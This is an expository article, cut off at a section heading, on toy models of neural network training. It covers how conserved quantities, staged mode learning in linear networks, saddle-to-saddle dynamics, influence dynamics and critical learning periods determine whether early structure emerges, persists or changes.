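# Toy Models of How Structure Emerges, Persists and Changes in Neural Network Training, and Why There Are Few

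## What a simple model of training must explain

A toy model of neural network training is a system that isolates one mechanism of a larger network and is simple enough to solve on paper or inspect completely. Researchers use these models to study how a network develops its internal organisation during training, and what happens to it as training continues. The smallest toy models have two adjustable numbers, while the networks they represent can have hundreds of billions.

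A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Its adjustable numbers are its weights. Training begins from an initial setting of the weights, the initialisation, which programmers usually draw at random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training data lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step: it works out how steeply the loss rises with each weight and moves that weight a little way in the opposite direction,

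θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step.

As η shrinks towards zero, the jumps merge into a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealisation is called gradient flow, and many of the field's exact solutions describe it. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, anyone who trains a network can record every weight and every gradient. But the weights all influence one another, so knowing the rule that moves them is not enough to tell where they will go.

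### The test for persistence

Structure means any measurable, organised feature of a trained network, such as a direction the network has learned to detect, a circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation), a division of labour among neurons, or a stable behaviour. Structure emerges when it appears during training, persists if it survives further training, and changes if further training alters, replaces or erases it.

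Training is path dependent when two runs that end on the same data and the same objective finish differently because their histories differed. In AI safety research, the Alignment Forum post *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* uses the term for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, early circuits shape later ones, and inspecting a model halfway through training reveals a good deal about the final model. If it is low, later training wipes out the early circuits, or every route leads to the same solution. The post leaves open whether path dependence is high or low, and its commenters disagree. One proposes judging each training process separately, which is sensible because small changes to a training recipe can reverse the answer.

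We can test whether a case meets the definition by holding the final data and objective fixed, varying what came before, and seeing whether the outcome differs. Fixing the final stage matters because networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. A network that learned task A and then task B will differ from one that learned B and then A simply because each retains its last task better.

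Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran this test on small image classifiers. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The networks in these matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of individual images. Their internal activity also differed, by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means that two networks arrange the same images in the same way. When Mutlu extended the shared phase to 50,000 updates in five pairs, the difference was 0.190 and showed no sign of fading. A difference also appeared when the two early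 tasks used the same ten digits and differed only in whether the images were rotated.

It is less clear what had persisted. Given plenty of labelled examples, a new classifier trained on the internal activity of either twin did about equally well, so the twins held much the same information in different arrangements. Runs can also diverge without any learned structure to cause it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that altering a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though the same alteration later does not. Mutlu's controls include no pair that differs only by such an alteration. The experiment therefore establishes path dependence in a small network, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks.

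### A difference that the data leave alone

A model with two weights is enough to show how a trained network's weights can still depend on where they started. Suppose the network outputs the sum w₁ + w₂, and the target is 2. With the loss L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the slope is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both weights, so every step of gradient descent changes them equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Training from (0, 0) raises both weights to 1. Training from (3, 0), where the sum is 1 too high, lowers each by 0.5, to (2.5, −0.5). Both runs fit the target perfectly, but w₁ − w₂ is still 0 in the first and 3 in the second.

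The same thing happens in linear regression with more weights than data points. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes how the initialisation sets the component of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs, and how gradient descent leaves it unchanged. That component can still affect the outputs on new inputs. If we treat the example as a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the input (1, 1) with target 2, then on the new input (1, 0) the first run outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5.

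More data can remove the final weights' dependence on the starting weights. If a second example requires w₁ − w₂ = 0, the loss has a single minimum at (1, 1), and training reaches it from every starting point.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, removes the effect of the starting weights without any new data. It pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size. Under gradient flow the difference w₁ − w₂ then shrinks as e^(−λt), and both runs end at w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ), just short of (1, 1) when λ is small. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that in linear regression, gradient descent with a small amount of weight decay ends close to the solution with the smallest weights, whatever the start. Without weight decay, it reaches that solution only from suitable starts, such as zero.

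The erasure is slow, however, because the difference fades only at rate λ, while the sum approaches its final value at rate 2 + λ. With λ = 0.01, when the sum has covered 99% of the distance to its final value, the difference still has about 98% of its original size. If training stops once the loss looks flat, the difference will seem permanent, but it will have nearly vanished after two hundred times as much training, so a claim that something persists means little unless it specifies the length of training.

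### Equal outputs, unequal weights

In the second example the network multiplies its two weights instead of adding them, as a network with two layers does in its simplest form. The target for the product uv is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Gradient flow gives

du/dt = (1 − uv)v, dv/dt = (1 − uv)u.

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v makes their right-hand sides equal, so u² − v² never changes. A run from (0.1, 0.1) has u² − v² = 0 and ends at (1, 1), where the network outputs 1. A run from about (1.94, 0) has u² − v² = 3.75 and ends at (2, 0.5), where the output is also 1.

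*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived this conserved quantity for linear networks, where each independent input-output pattern follows equations of this form and strong patterns are learned before weak ones. The paper traced the quantity to a symmetry, because doubling u and halving v leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In physics, Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry of a system to a conserved quantity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys how the same reasoning applies to neural network weights.

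The two networks differ in how they respond to what comes next. If the target changes from 1 to some other value y, the product p = uv moves according to

dp/dt = (y − p)(u² + v²).

The factor u² + v² is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so the second network starts to adapt more than twice as fast. The gap is wider when the target is y = 0. The balanced network's product falls as 1/(1 + 2t), ever more slowly, because both weights shrink towards (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. The unbalanced network's product falls exponentially, at a rate of about 4 throughout. No test of outputs on the first task could have distinguished the two networks. An outcome in the test for persistence can therefore be a behaviour, an internal arrangement or a response to further training, and two runs may agree on one but differ on another.

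The memory in u² − v² is also more robust than the one in w₁ − w₂, the difference between two added weights, which a second training example was enough to erase. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) define a conservation law as a quantity that gradient flow keeps constant from every initialisation and on every data set, and u² − v² is one. In a two-layer network of ReLU neurons (units that pass positive signals on and output zero otherwise), the sum of each hidden neuron's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. These are the network's only conservation laws. Marcotte and colleagues found matching laws for attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another.

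### What wears a conserved quantity away

Conservation laws hold for gradient flow, but real training departs from it in several ways. Weight decay shrinks u² − v² in proportion to e^(−2λt). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that in a wider family of models, the imbalances stay constant without decay but vanish with it from any starting point. Finite steps also shrink u² − v², since one step of gradient descent on the product example multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − uv)², which is slightly less than 1 for small η until the error reaches zero. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies this effect in detail. The shrinkage stops when the network fits its target exactly, but large learning rates or noisy targets prevent the error from settling at zero, so the weights keep drifting towards balance.

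Under SGD with a small learning rate η, conserved quantities drift only slightly. Marcotte and colleagues proved that the expected change is at most proportional to the number of steps times η², provided the gradients stay bounded, and they observed the η² scaling in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They followed that network for only 50 steps, so the experiment confirms the scaling but is little guide to a full training run. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, breaks the conservation laws outright. For a simplified version of Adam, they searched two-layer linear networks numerically and found a conserved quantity only when each layer had a single weight.

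In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of many different sizes and compared their final test accuracies. With SGD at a low learning rate, every network in one series fitted more than 99.5% of its training images, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (full passes through the data) left that spread essentially unchanged. The spread was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, 0.3 with SGD using a larger learning rate and weight decay, and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe.

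So the toy model's mechanism operates in real networks, but ordinary training practice mostly suppresses it. This conclusion applies only to one kind of trace, the overall size of the initial weights. A circuit learned early in training might lie in weight directions that weight decay barely changes, because changing them would raise the loss. Mutlu's networks were trained without weight decay, so that experiment doesn't show whether their differences would persist under a standard training recipe.

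### Lazy and rich training

The speed factor u² + v² equals √(δ² + 4p²), where δ is the conserved u² − v² and p is the product. If δ is large compared with p, the speed factor hardly changes, and p approaches its target exponentially from the start. If δ is zero, the factor is 2p, so p grows slowly while it is small and then accelerates. The unbalanced run above reaches half its target after about 0.18 units of time, and the balanced run after 2.3. In large networks, the counterpart of the steady case is the lazy regime, in which the internal features barely move and many tiny weight changes add up to a good fit. In the rich regime, the task reshapes the features. Simon and colleagues describe the usual way to control the regime, which is to scale the network's output up for lazier training or down for richer training. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) showed that the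 balance between layers matters too. Fast feature learning requires balanced layers in linear networks, but in nonlinear ones an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed it up. In lazy training, the initial features survive because nothing acts on them, and no new internal structure emerges whose persistence anyone could study.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An exact solution, such as the conservation of u² − v², proves that a mechanism follows from stated assumptions and shows how it depends on every quantity involved. Outside those assumptions, the mechanism is a hypothesis. For example, weight decay turns a memory that lasts forever into one that lasts for a time of order 1/λ, which the original equations cannot show because they omit weight decay. Approximate reductions cover larger systems by replacing a network's many weights with a few summary quantities.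 These become accurate in some limit, such as very wide layers or very small initial weights, so their predictions need checking at realistic sizes. Simon and colleagues count both kinds of result as evidence that a general theory of deep learning is emerging.

Controlled experiments change one factor and hold the rest fixed, as Mutlu did with task order and Das and colleagues did with the size of the initial weights. They can show that the factor caused a difference in the networks studied, but often not how. Observing large models provides evidence about the systems people actually use, but there is usually no second model for comparison. A large model normally has one training history, and training another with the same final data and a different past is expensive. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post recommended a public set of language models from Stanford, with five runs each of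 two sizes of GPT-2 and 600 saved checkpoints. Those runs differ in their random seeds, so they can show how much training varies from one run to the next, which the post treats as a separate question from whether circuits survive.

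## Linear networks and the order in which structure appears

Linear networks with many inputs, many outputs and a layer of hidden neurons acquire several pieces of structure one after another, in an order that depends on the data. The 2013 paper by Saxe and colleagues solved these networks exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, uses that solution to explain why they, like children, learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish.

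### One equation for each pattern

The network turns an input vector x into the output W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons and W₂ the weights out of them. A single matrix could compute the same function. Training behaves differently with two, because each matrix multiplies the other's effect. For a squared error, gradient flow gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

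Here C is the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs in the training data, and τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. These equations assume whitened inputs, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

A change of coordinates untangles them. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix C as a sum of simple patterns, C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and each term is a mode. The vector v picks out a direction among the inputs, u lists the output features that go with it, and the singular value s measures the strength of the association. Suppose the initial weights are small and already line up with the modes, so that each mode passes through the hidden layer along its own direction. Let c be the strength with which W₁ carries a mode, and d the strength with which W₂ does. The matrix equations then split into separate pairs,

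τ dc/dt = d(s − cd), τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

which are the equations of the product example with s as the target. The network's overall strength for the mode, a = cd, therefore has the same speed factor as before, c² + d². Small random weights make c and d roughly equal, so this factor is 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Every mode follows its own copy of this equation, unaffected by the others. Integrating from an initial strength a₀ gives

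a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The curve is S-shaped. While a is tiny it grows exponentially, at rate 2s/τ, but from so low a base that the loss hardly moves. Growth is fastest at a = s/2 and slows as the remaining error runs out. Setting a = s/2 gives the half-learning time,

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

### Timing two modes

If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at a₀ = 0.001, the strong mode is half learned at about 1.04τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak mode has reached only 0.8% of its target. The strong mode climbs from 10% to 90% of its target between 0.76τ and 1.31τ, and the weak mode does so between 2.35τ and 4.55τ. Between these climbs, the loss, which started at 8.5, falls only from about 0.57 to 0.41. The loss therefore drops, plateaus and drops again, although the data and learning rate stay the same.

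Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. Dividing a₀ by ten delays the halfway point by 0.29τ for the strong mode and 1.15τ for the weak one, but each climb takes as long as before. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show in the *Supplementary Information* to the 2019 paper that the climb's share of the total training time approaches zero as the initial weights do.

None of this happens in a network with a single weight matrix. Its equation is τ db/dt = s − b, so a mode that starts at zero is half learned at 0.69τ whatever its strength. The staging therefore comes from multiplying two layers of weights, and it doesn't require nonlinear neurons. According to the same supplement, adding more layers slows learning modestly and keeps the S-shape.

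The derivation assumed aligned weights, which random initialisation does not provide. Unaligned modes compete for hidden neurons, and this competition eventually makes them nearly independent. In simulations with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, apart from some delay. Networks of tanh neurons, whose outputs level off for large inputs, did the same, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. The solution also extends to unwhitened inputs with unequal variances, provided their main directions still match the modes. A mode with input variance δ then settles at s/δ instead of s, while s still sets its early growth rate. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) uses this version of the solution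 to follow the same modes through successive generations of networks.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The standard illustration has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item's identity and must output its features. One feature belongs to all four items, one to both animals, one to both plants, and each item has one of its own, such as "can fly" for the canary.

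The singular values of this table are √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest mode captures what all four items have in common, and the next separates animals from plants. The two weakest modes separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. With a₀ = 0.001 and the table's own scale, the half-learning times are 1.49τ for the common mode, 2.15τ for the animal–plant mode and 3.45τ for the two fine distinctions. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it accounts for features of all four items rather than only two.

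Saxe and colleagues proved that the same ordering holds for a family of data sets in which features pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate along a branch. Broader splits in the tree have larger singular values, so the network learns them sooner. This accounts for earlier simulations of nonlinear networks, whose internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. In the linear model, two items have nearly the same hidden activity until the mode that distinguishes them grows. If the network has several hidden layers, each one contains all the distinctions, so the model doesn't support the idea that some layers hold the broad categories and others the fine ones.

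Learning in this order produces temporary errors. The table shows the network's output for "can fly" after it learns each mode, assuming the stages don't overlap.

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Plus animal–plant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus canary–salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No salmon in the training data can fly, yet the network's output for whether a salmon can fly rises to a half before falling to zero. Gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in total error, and treating all animals alike reduces the total even though it makes this one output less accurate. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. In a network with a single weight matrix, by contrast, every output moves steadily towards its correct value.

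The network learns modes in order of strength, so it learns a broader distinction first only if that distinction's mode is stronger. If the members of sibling groups tend to have opposite features, the finer split becomes stronger and the broader one weaker, and the network can learn an intermediate category first. Saxe and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why people in some experiments learn intermediate categories before broader ones.

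In noisy data some categories never appear at all. Suppose a category consists of K_o items that share K_f features, in an environment of N_o items and N_f features. If those features occur with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere, the network learns the category only when

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

exceeds 1. In an environment of 1,000 items and 1,600 features where the first factor equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and the network picks it up. A category of 30 items and 40 features scores 0.95 and stays buried in the noise, however long training lasts.

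### Learning the average first

The common mode in the first row of the table makes the network output the average of the training outputs for every input. The network learned this mode first because all four items shared a feature. Without that feature, the mode's strength drops to √3, the same as that of the animal–plant mode. The network then learns both modes together, and its "can fly" output for the oak never rises.

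A bias term breaks this tie. Biases are trainable numbers that a network adds to its neurons' inputs regardless of the example, so they act like weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Adding biases to the hidden neurons in the four-item example raises the strength of the average mode from √3 to √15, or about 3.87, and leaves the other modes unchanged. The average mode then grows more than twice as fast as the animal–plant mode, even if the biases start at zero.

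In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) solved the linear network with biases and proved a general version of this result. The average mode is the strongest if, for both inputs and outputs, the similarities between items are positive and every item has the same total similarity to the others. Hierarchies with equal branches meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover natural data, which meet them only roughly.

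Experiments on convolutional networks, a standard design for images, suggest that the effect also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover. Rubruck and colleagues trained them to map eight classes of handwritten digits to hierarchical labels, and the outputs moved towards the average before they began to depend on the image. This happened even without biases, because the similarity between ordinary images has the same effect as a bias. When the researchers removed the similarity between classes by placing each class in its own region of a larger image, networks without biases did not go through the early average phase.

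They also trained people over three days to match pictures of planets with sets of plants. The correct labels formed a three-level hierarchy in which top-level labels applied to the most planets. Early in training, participants became worse at rejecting top-level labels that did not apply, as they would if they answered according to how common each label was. Linear networks with biases and convolutional networks also got worse at this early in training, but linear networks without biases did not. The human result replicated in a second group of participants. The comparison is qualitative and cannot show whether people have something like a bias term or were responding to similarities between the pictures.

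The average remains in the trained network. In the four-item example with biases, the biases still apply to an input unlike any of the four, and the network responds with four-fifths of the average output. Rubruck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained networks reverted to the average on unfamiliar inputs. At least in the linear case, the network would reach the same final solution if it learned its modes in another order, so learning the average early is not why it remains.

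### How one example's effect on another changes

If a network learns in stages, a training example that helps with one stage may hinder the next. The influence of one example on another is how much the second example's loss changes when the first is given more or less weight in training. Standard methods calculate influence once, for the finished network. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked it throughout the training of a linear network on eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine.

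They retrained the network without the dog and compared its losses on the other items with the original network's at each point in training. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered it later, while the network was separating mammals from birds. The dog's influence peaked when the internal representations split. A formula derived from the exact solution gave a similar pattern, as did a statistical estimate that needs no retraining.

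The canary and the salmon show why the sign flips. Before the network separates animals from plants, its hidden activity is similar for the canary and the salmon, so an update that raises the "can move" output for one also raises it for the other. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, it only has left to learn about the canary that it flies and does not swim. The hidden activity for the two still overlaps, so each update on the canary now pushes the salmon's outputs the wrong way.

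Timing matters for short interruptions too. Lee and colleagues removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped most at around epoch 6,000. They measured the loss only during each interruption, so the experiment shows when an example matters most, but not whether missing it has a lasting effect. In the linear model with small initial weights, it should have none, because the modes move toward the same targets once the dog returns.

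The paper found similar reversals in the 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of public language models. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon afterwards each hindered the other. The paper also studied the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. Giving repeated sequences more weight just as this circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. These results can't be checked against an exact solution, but they make it less likely that changing influence is peculiar to linear networks.

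### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus occur near saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. With modes of strength 4 and 1, training starts near the saddle where the network has learned neither mode. It slows down near another saddle, where the network has fully learned the strong mode and none of the weak one, and ends at the minimum where it has learned both.

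*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, preprint December 2025, ICLR 2026) extends this picture well beyond linear networks. Its two most general theorems apply to any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units, such as hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

By one theorem, wherever the gradient vanishes in a narrow network, it also vanishes at a matching point in every wider network, where the wider network computes the same function. The best solution with one unit usually leaves some error, and a wider network can stall at the matching point. By the other theorem, gradient flow preserves certain relations between units. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. Together,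 the theorems imply that there are routes along which the network's solutions become more complex in steps, using one unit, then two, then three, and so on.

Training may not follow such routes even though they exist. To address this, Zhang and colleagues analysed how two-layer networks move away from near-zero weights. In linear networks, weights along the strongest mode outgrow the rest. If the initial weights have size ε, the others are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the leading weights reach order 1. In the timing example, ε is √0.001, or 0.03, and the estimate is 0.075. The exact solution gives 0.09 when the strong mode is halfway, so the estimate is close for an order-of-magnitude formula.

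Stages have a different cause in networks whose units respond to products of their own weights, such as linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models. A unit's weights grow faster as they get larger, so the unit with the largest initial weights outgrows the others. The random initialisation therefore affects which attention head learns the first pattern, even if every run ends up computing the same function.

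Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they use heuristic arguments and simulations to get from this early growth to a complete sequence of stages, and they offer their account of deeper networks as a conjecture. Their simulations do show stages in ReLU networks, convolutional networks and several deep networks.

The theory also predicts when stages should disappear. In a linear network, making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first, after which the network learns all the modes at once. In linear self-attention, the same change shortens the plateaus but doesn't remove them, because they come from differences in the heads' initial sizes. Adding heads also shortens them, since the largest initial values are then closer together. Adding hidden neurons to a linear network makes little difference. Simulations confirmed these predictions.

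The plateaus gradually shorten as the random initial weights get larger, and networks with very large random weights generally learn smoothly. But large initial weights can still produce stages, without the plateau at the start, if they already confine a linear network to a few modes. If they confine it to exactly as many modes as the task requires, the loss falls quickly with no stages. There are also no stages when one unit is enough for the whole task, as in a linear network with a single output. Networks of tanh neurons probably lack stages in general, because the relations between units that the theory requires do not hold for tanh. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence about how a network is organised internally.

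### Why early structure survives in these models

With fixed data and enough hidden neurons, each mode in the exact solution rises to its target and stays there. The animal–plant distinction persists to the end of training because no later mode acts against it, so its persistence is never tested. The solution also allows almost no path dependence, since a ends at s for every positive a₀. The initial weights fix how the modes are spread across the hidden neurons, and two runs may differ by a rotation of their hidden activity. A rotation leaves the distances between items unchanged, so it can't explain the lasting differences in internal arrangement that Mutlu measured in image classifiers.

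A network with fewer hidden neurons than modes is an exception, because it cannot learn them all. Saxe and colleagues point out that with N hidden neurons, only the solution containing the N strongest modes is stable. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron starts out almost perfectly aligned with the weaker of two modes. It learns that mode and appears to settle, but any trace of the stronger mode grows at rate (s₁ − s₂)/τ and eventually replaces it. Early structure can disappear in a linear network even though the data never change, but only if the network has too few neurons and an unusual starting point.

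The exact solution also covers a limited change in the data. If new data keep the same modes but reduce the strength of one from s to zero, that mode fades like the balanced product with a target of zero. Its strength in the network after time t is 1/(1/s + 2t/τ). After a long time this is close to τ/(2t) whatever s was, so strong and weak modes end up with nearly the same strength. The remaining strength speeds up relearning. A mode of strength 1 that has faded for 50τ still has a strength of about 0.01. If the original data return, it needs 2.30τ to reach the halfway point, compared with 3.45τ when it started from 0.001.

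A new task seldom has the same modes as the old one, and when the modes differ, the separate equations no longer hold. Saxe and colleagues note that their solution does not describe a network that already contains substantial knowledge when training begins. The solution explains why structure emerges and in what order, but it is little help in predicting whether that structure would survive opposing pressure from training. Linear networks with two competing pathways or two training stages add that pressure.

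## Linear networks in which early training decides the outcome

Temporary changes to the data early in training can lower a network's final accuracy, even if the network then trains for a long time on normal data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first trained a convolutional network on blurred images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then switched to sharp images for another 160 epochs, the full training time of a comparison network that never saw a blurred image. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the comparison network's.

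The experiment imitated childhood cataracts, which can leave a person with poor sight even after surgery. Biologists call the stretch of early life in which such a deficit does lasting damage a critical period. In a neural network, the term means an early stretch of training in which a temporary disturbance has lasting effects that a later one does not. Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and a late blur did little or no harm.

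The kind of disturbance mattered as well. Networks recovered almost fully from a period of training on upside-down images or randomly shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise carries no information about the photographs. Lost training time therefore can't be the main cause of the harm from blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images. They found critical periods in several kinds of network, with both Adam and SGD, and deeper networks suffered more.

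They also measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. It rose quickly at first and then fell, and sensitivity to blur changed similarly. After a long period of blur, the last layer had most of the Fisher information, and it still did after the sharp images returned. The measurements show when and where a network stops reorganising, but not why.

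A replication suggests that the damage lasts only under some training recipes. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blurring experiment with a ResNet-18 and found a similar loss of accuracy. The learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 140 blurred epochs it was about 1.4% of its initial value. Resetting it to that initial value when training switched to sharp images removed most of the loss. The falling learning rate isn't the whole cause, since Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant one.

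Critical periods can also be used to shorten training. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) estimated when the critical period ends from how quickly the weights turn away from their initial direction. At that point they cut back on randomly altered copies of the training images, which reduced training time by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

### Two pathways for one pattern

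Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical learning periods in networks with only linear neurons and a constant learning rate. Their model has two pathways, like a pair of eyes. Each is a deep linear network, and the model's output is the sum of their outputs.

Suppose the weights line up with the modes of the data, as in the exact solution for a single pathway, and every layer of a pathway carries a mode equally strongly. Let a and b be the strengths with which pathways A and B carry a mode of strength s. If each pathway has D layers of weights, gradient flow gives

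τ da/dt = D a^(2 − 2/D) (s − a − b), τ db/dt = D b^(2 − 2/D) (s − a − b).

Both equations contain the remaining error, s − a − b, so whatever one pathway learns leaves less for the other.

With two layers per pathway, a and b grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays constant unless a pathway is blocked, meaning its weights are frozen. If s = 1 and both pathways start at 0.001, blocking B for 0.35τ lets A double to 0.002. After the block ends, the ratio stays at 2 to 1 until the mode is fully learned, so A ends with two-thirds of the mode and B with one-third.

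When the pathways are deeper, the stronger one grows at a higher percentage rate, because the rate is proportional to a^(1 − 2/D) for A and b^(1 − 2/D) for B. A small head start therefore widens. The table shows the final division when A starts at 0.002 and B at 0.001.

| Layers per pathway | Pathway A's share | Pathway B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

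A block has no such effect once the pathways have learned the mode, because the error is then close to zero and neither pathway would change much even without the block. The pathways learn strong modes before weak ones, so each mode has its own critical period.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this by training two four-layer pathways, A and B, on a hierarchical task with eight items and blocking B for 150 epochs at different points in training. When they blocked B during epochs 0–150, A alone learned every mode. When they blocked B during epochs 400–550, A alone learned the four weakest modes, which neither pathway had learned before the block, and the pathways shared the stronger modes equally. Blocking B during epochs 750–900 changed almost nothing. Three-layer pathways with tanh or ReLU neurons behaved similarly, though in the ReLU network, blocking B in the middle period also slightly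 affected modes that the pathways had partly learned.

Kleinman and colleagues also simulated a 1972 animal experiment in which R. W. Guillery closed one eye and damaged a small area of the other. They blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway A from carrying the second-strongest mode. Once the block ended, B learned that mode and no others, so the block had not destroyed its ability to learn. When A was unrestricted, B learned nothing because A had already removed the error that would have trained it.

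The division between pathways persists, like the difference w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight example, because the data determine only the sum. But this trace of early training can survive weight decay, a common practice that erases others. With two layers per pathway, weight decay shrinks a and b by the same percentage, which preserves their ratio. With more layers, it makes the division more extreme, because the weaker pathway receives too little gradient to offset the decay and gradually fades.

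Blocking a pathway differs from blurring an image because the frozen pathway still contributed its output and the training data never changed. The complete network also learned the same input–output function regardless of when the block occurred. The model explains a lasting change in the division of labour between pathways, but not the loss of accuracy that Achille and colleagues observed.

### When a first task damages a second

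To study accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network must fill in the missing entries of a table. Their tables were 100 by 100, and the network was usually trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. It represented the table as a product of several weight matrices. Many tables agree with the same 2,000 entries, but gradient descent from small weights tends to find one of low rank, meaning one that consists of only a few modes. This helps when the true table also has low rank.

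The network trained first on a table of rank 10 and then, for 30,000 epochs, on a different table of rank 5. The longer it trained on the first table, the worse it predicted the missing entries of the second. The relative damage was greater with three layers of weights than with two. With a single layer, the first task did no harm, but only because gradient descent never changes a single-layer network's predictions for the missing entries, so they were poor anyway.

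If the switch came within about 10,000 epochs, the network had learned few modes of the first table and could still find a low-rank solution to the second. If it came later, the network already had many modes and kept too many of them while fitting the new entries. Starting with a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no damage. The rank-10 table also did none when the network was trained on 4,000 entries, because the network then ended with exactly five modes regardless of its history. Leftover structure therefore survives only where it is consistent with the new data.

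Kleinman and colleagues always put the first task at the start of training and varied only how long it lasted. Their experiment shows that a bad start can do lasting harm. It does not show that the same disturbance would be harmless later, so it is better evidence about pretraining than about critical periods in the strict sense.

### Starting from existing knowledge

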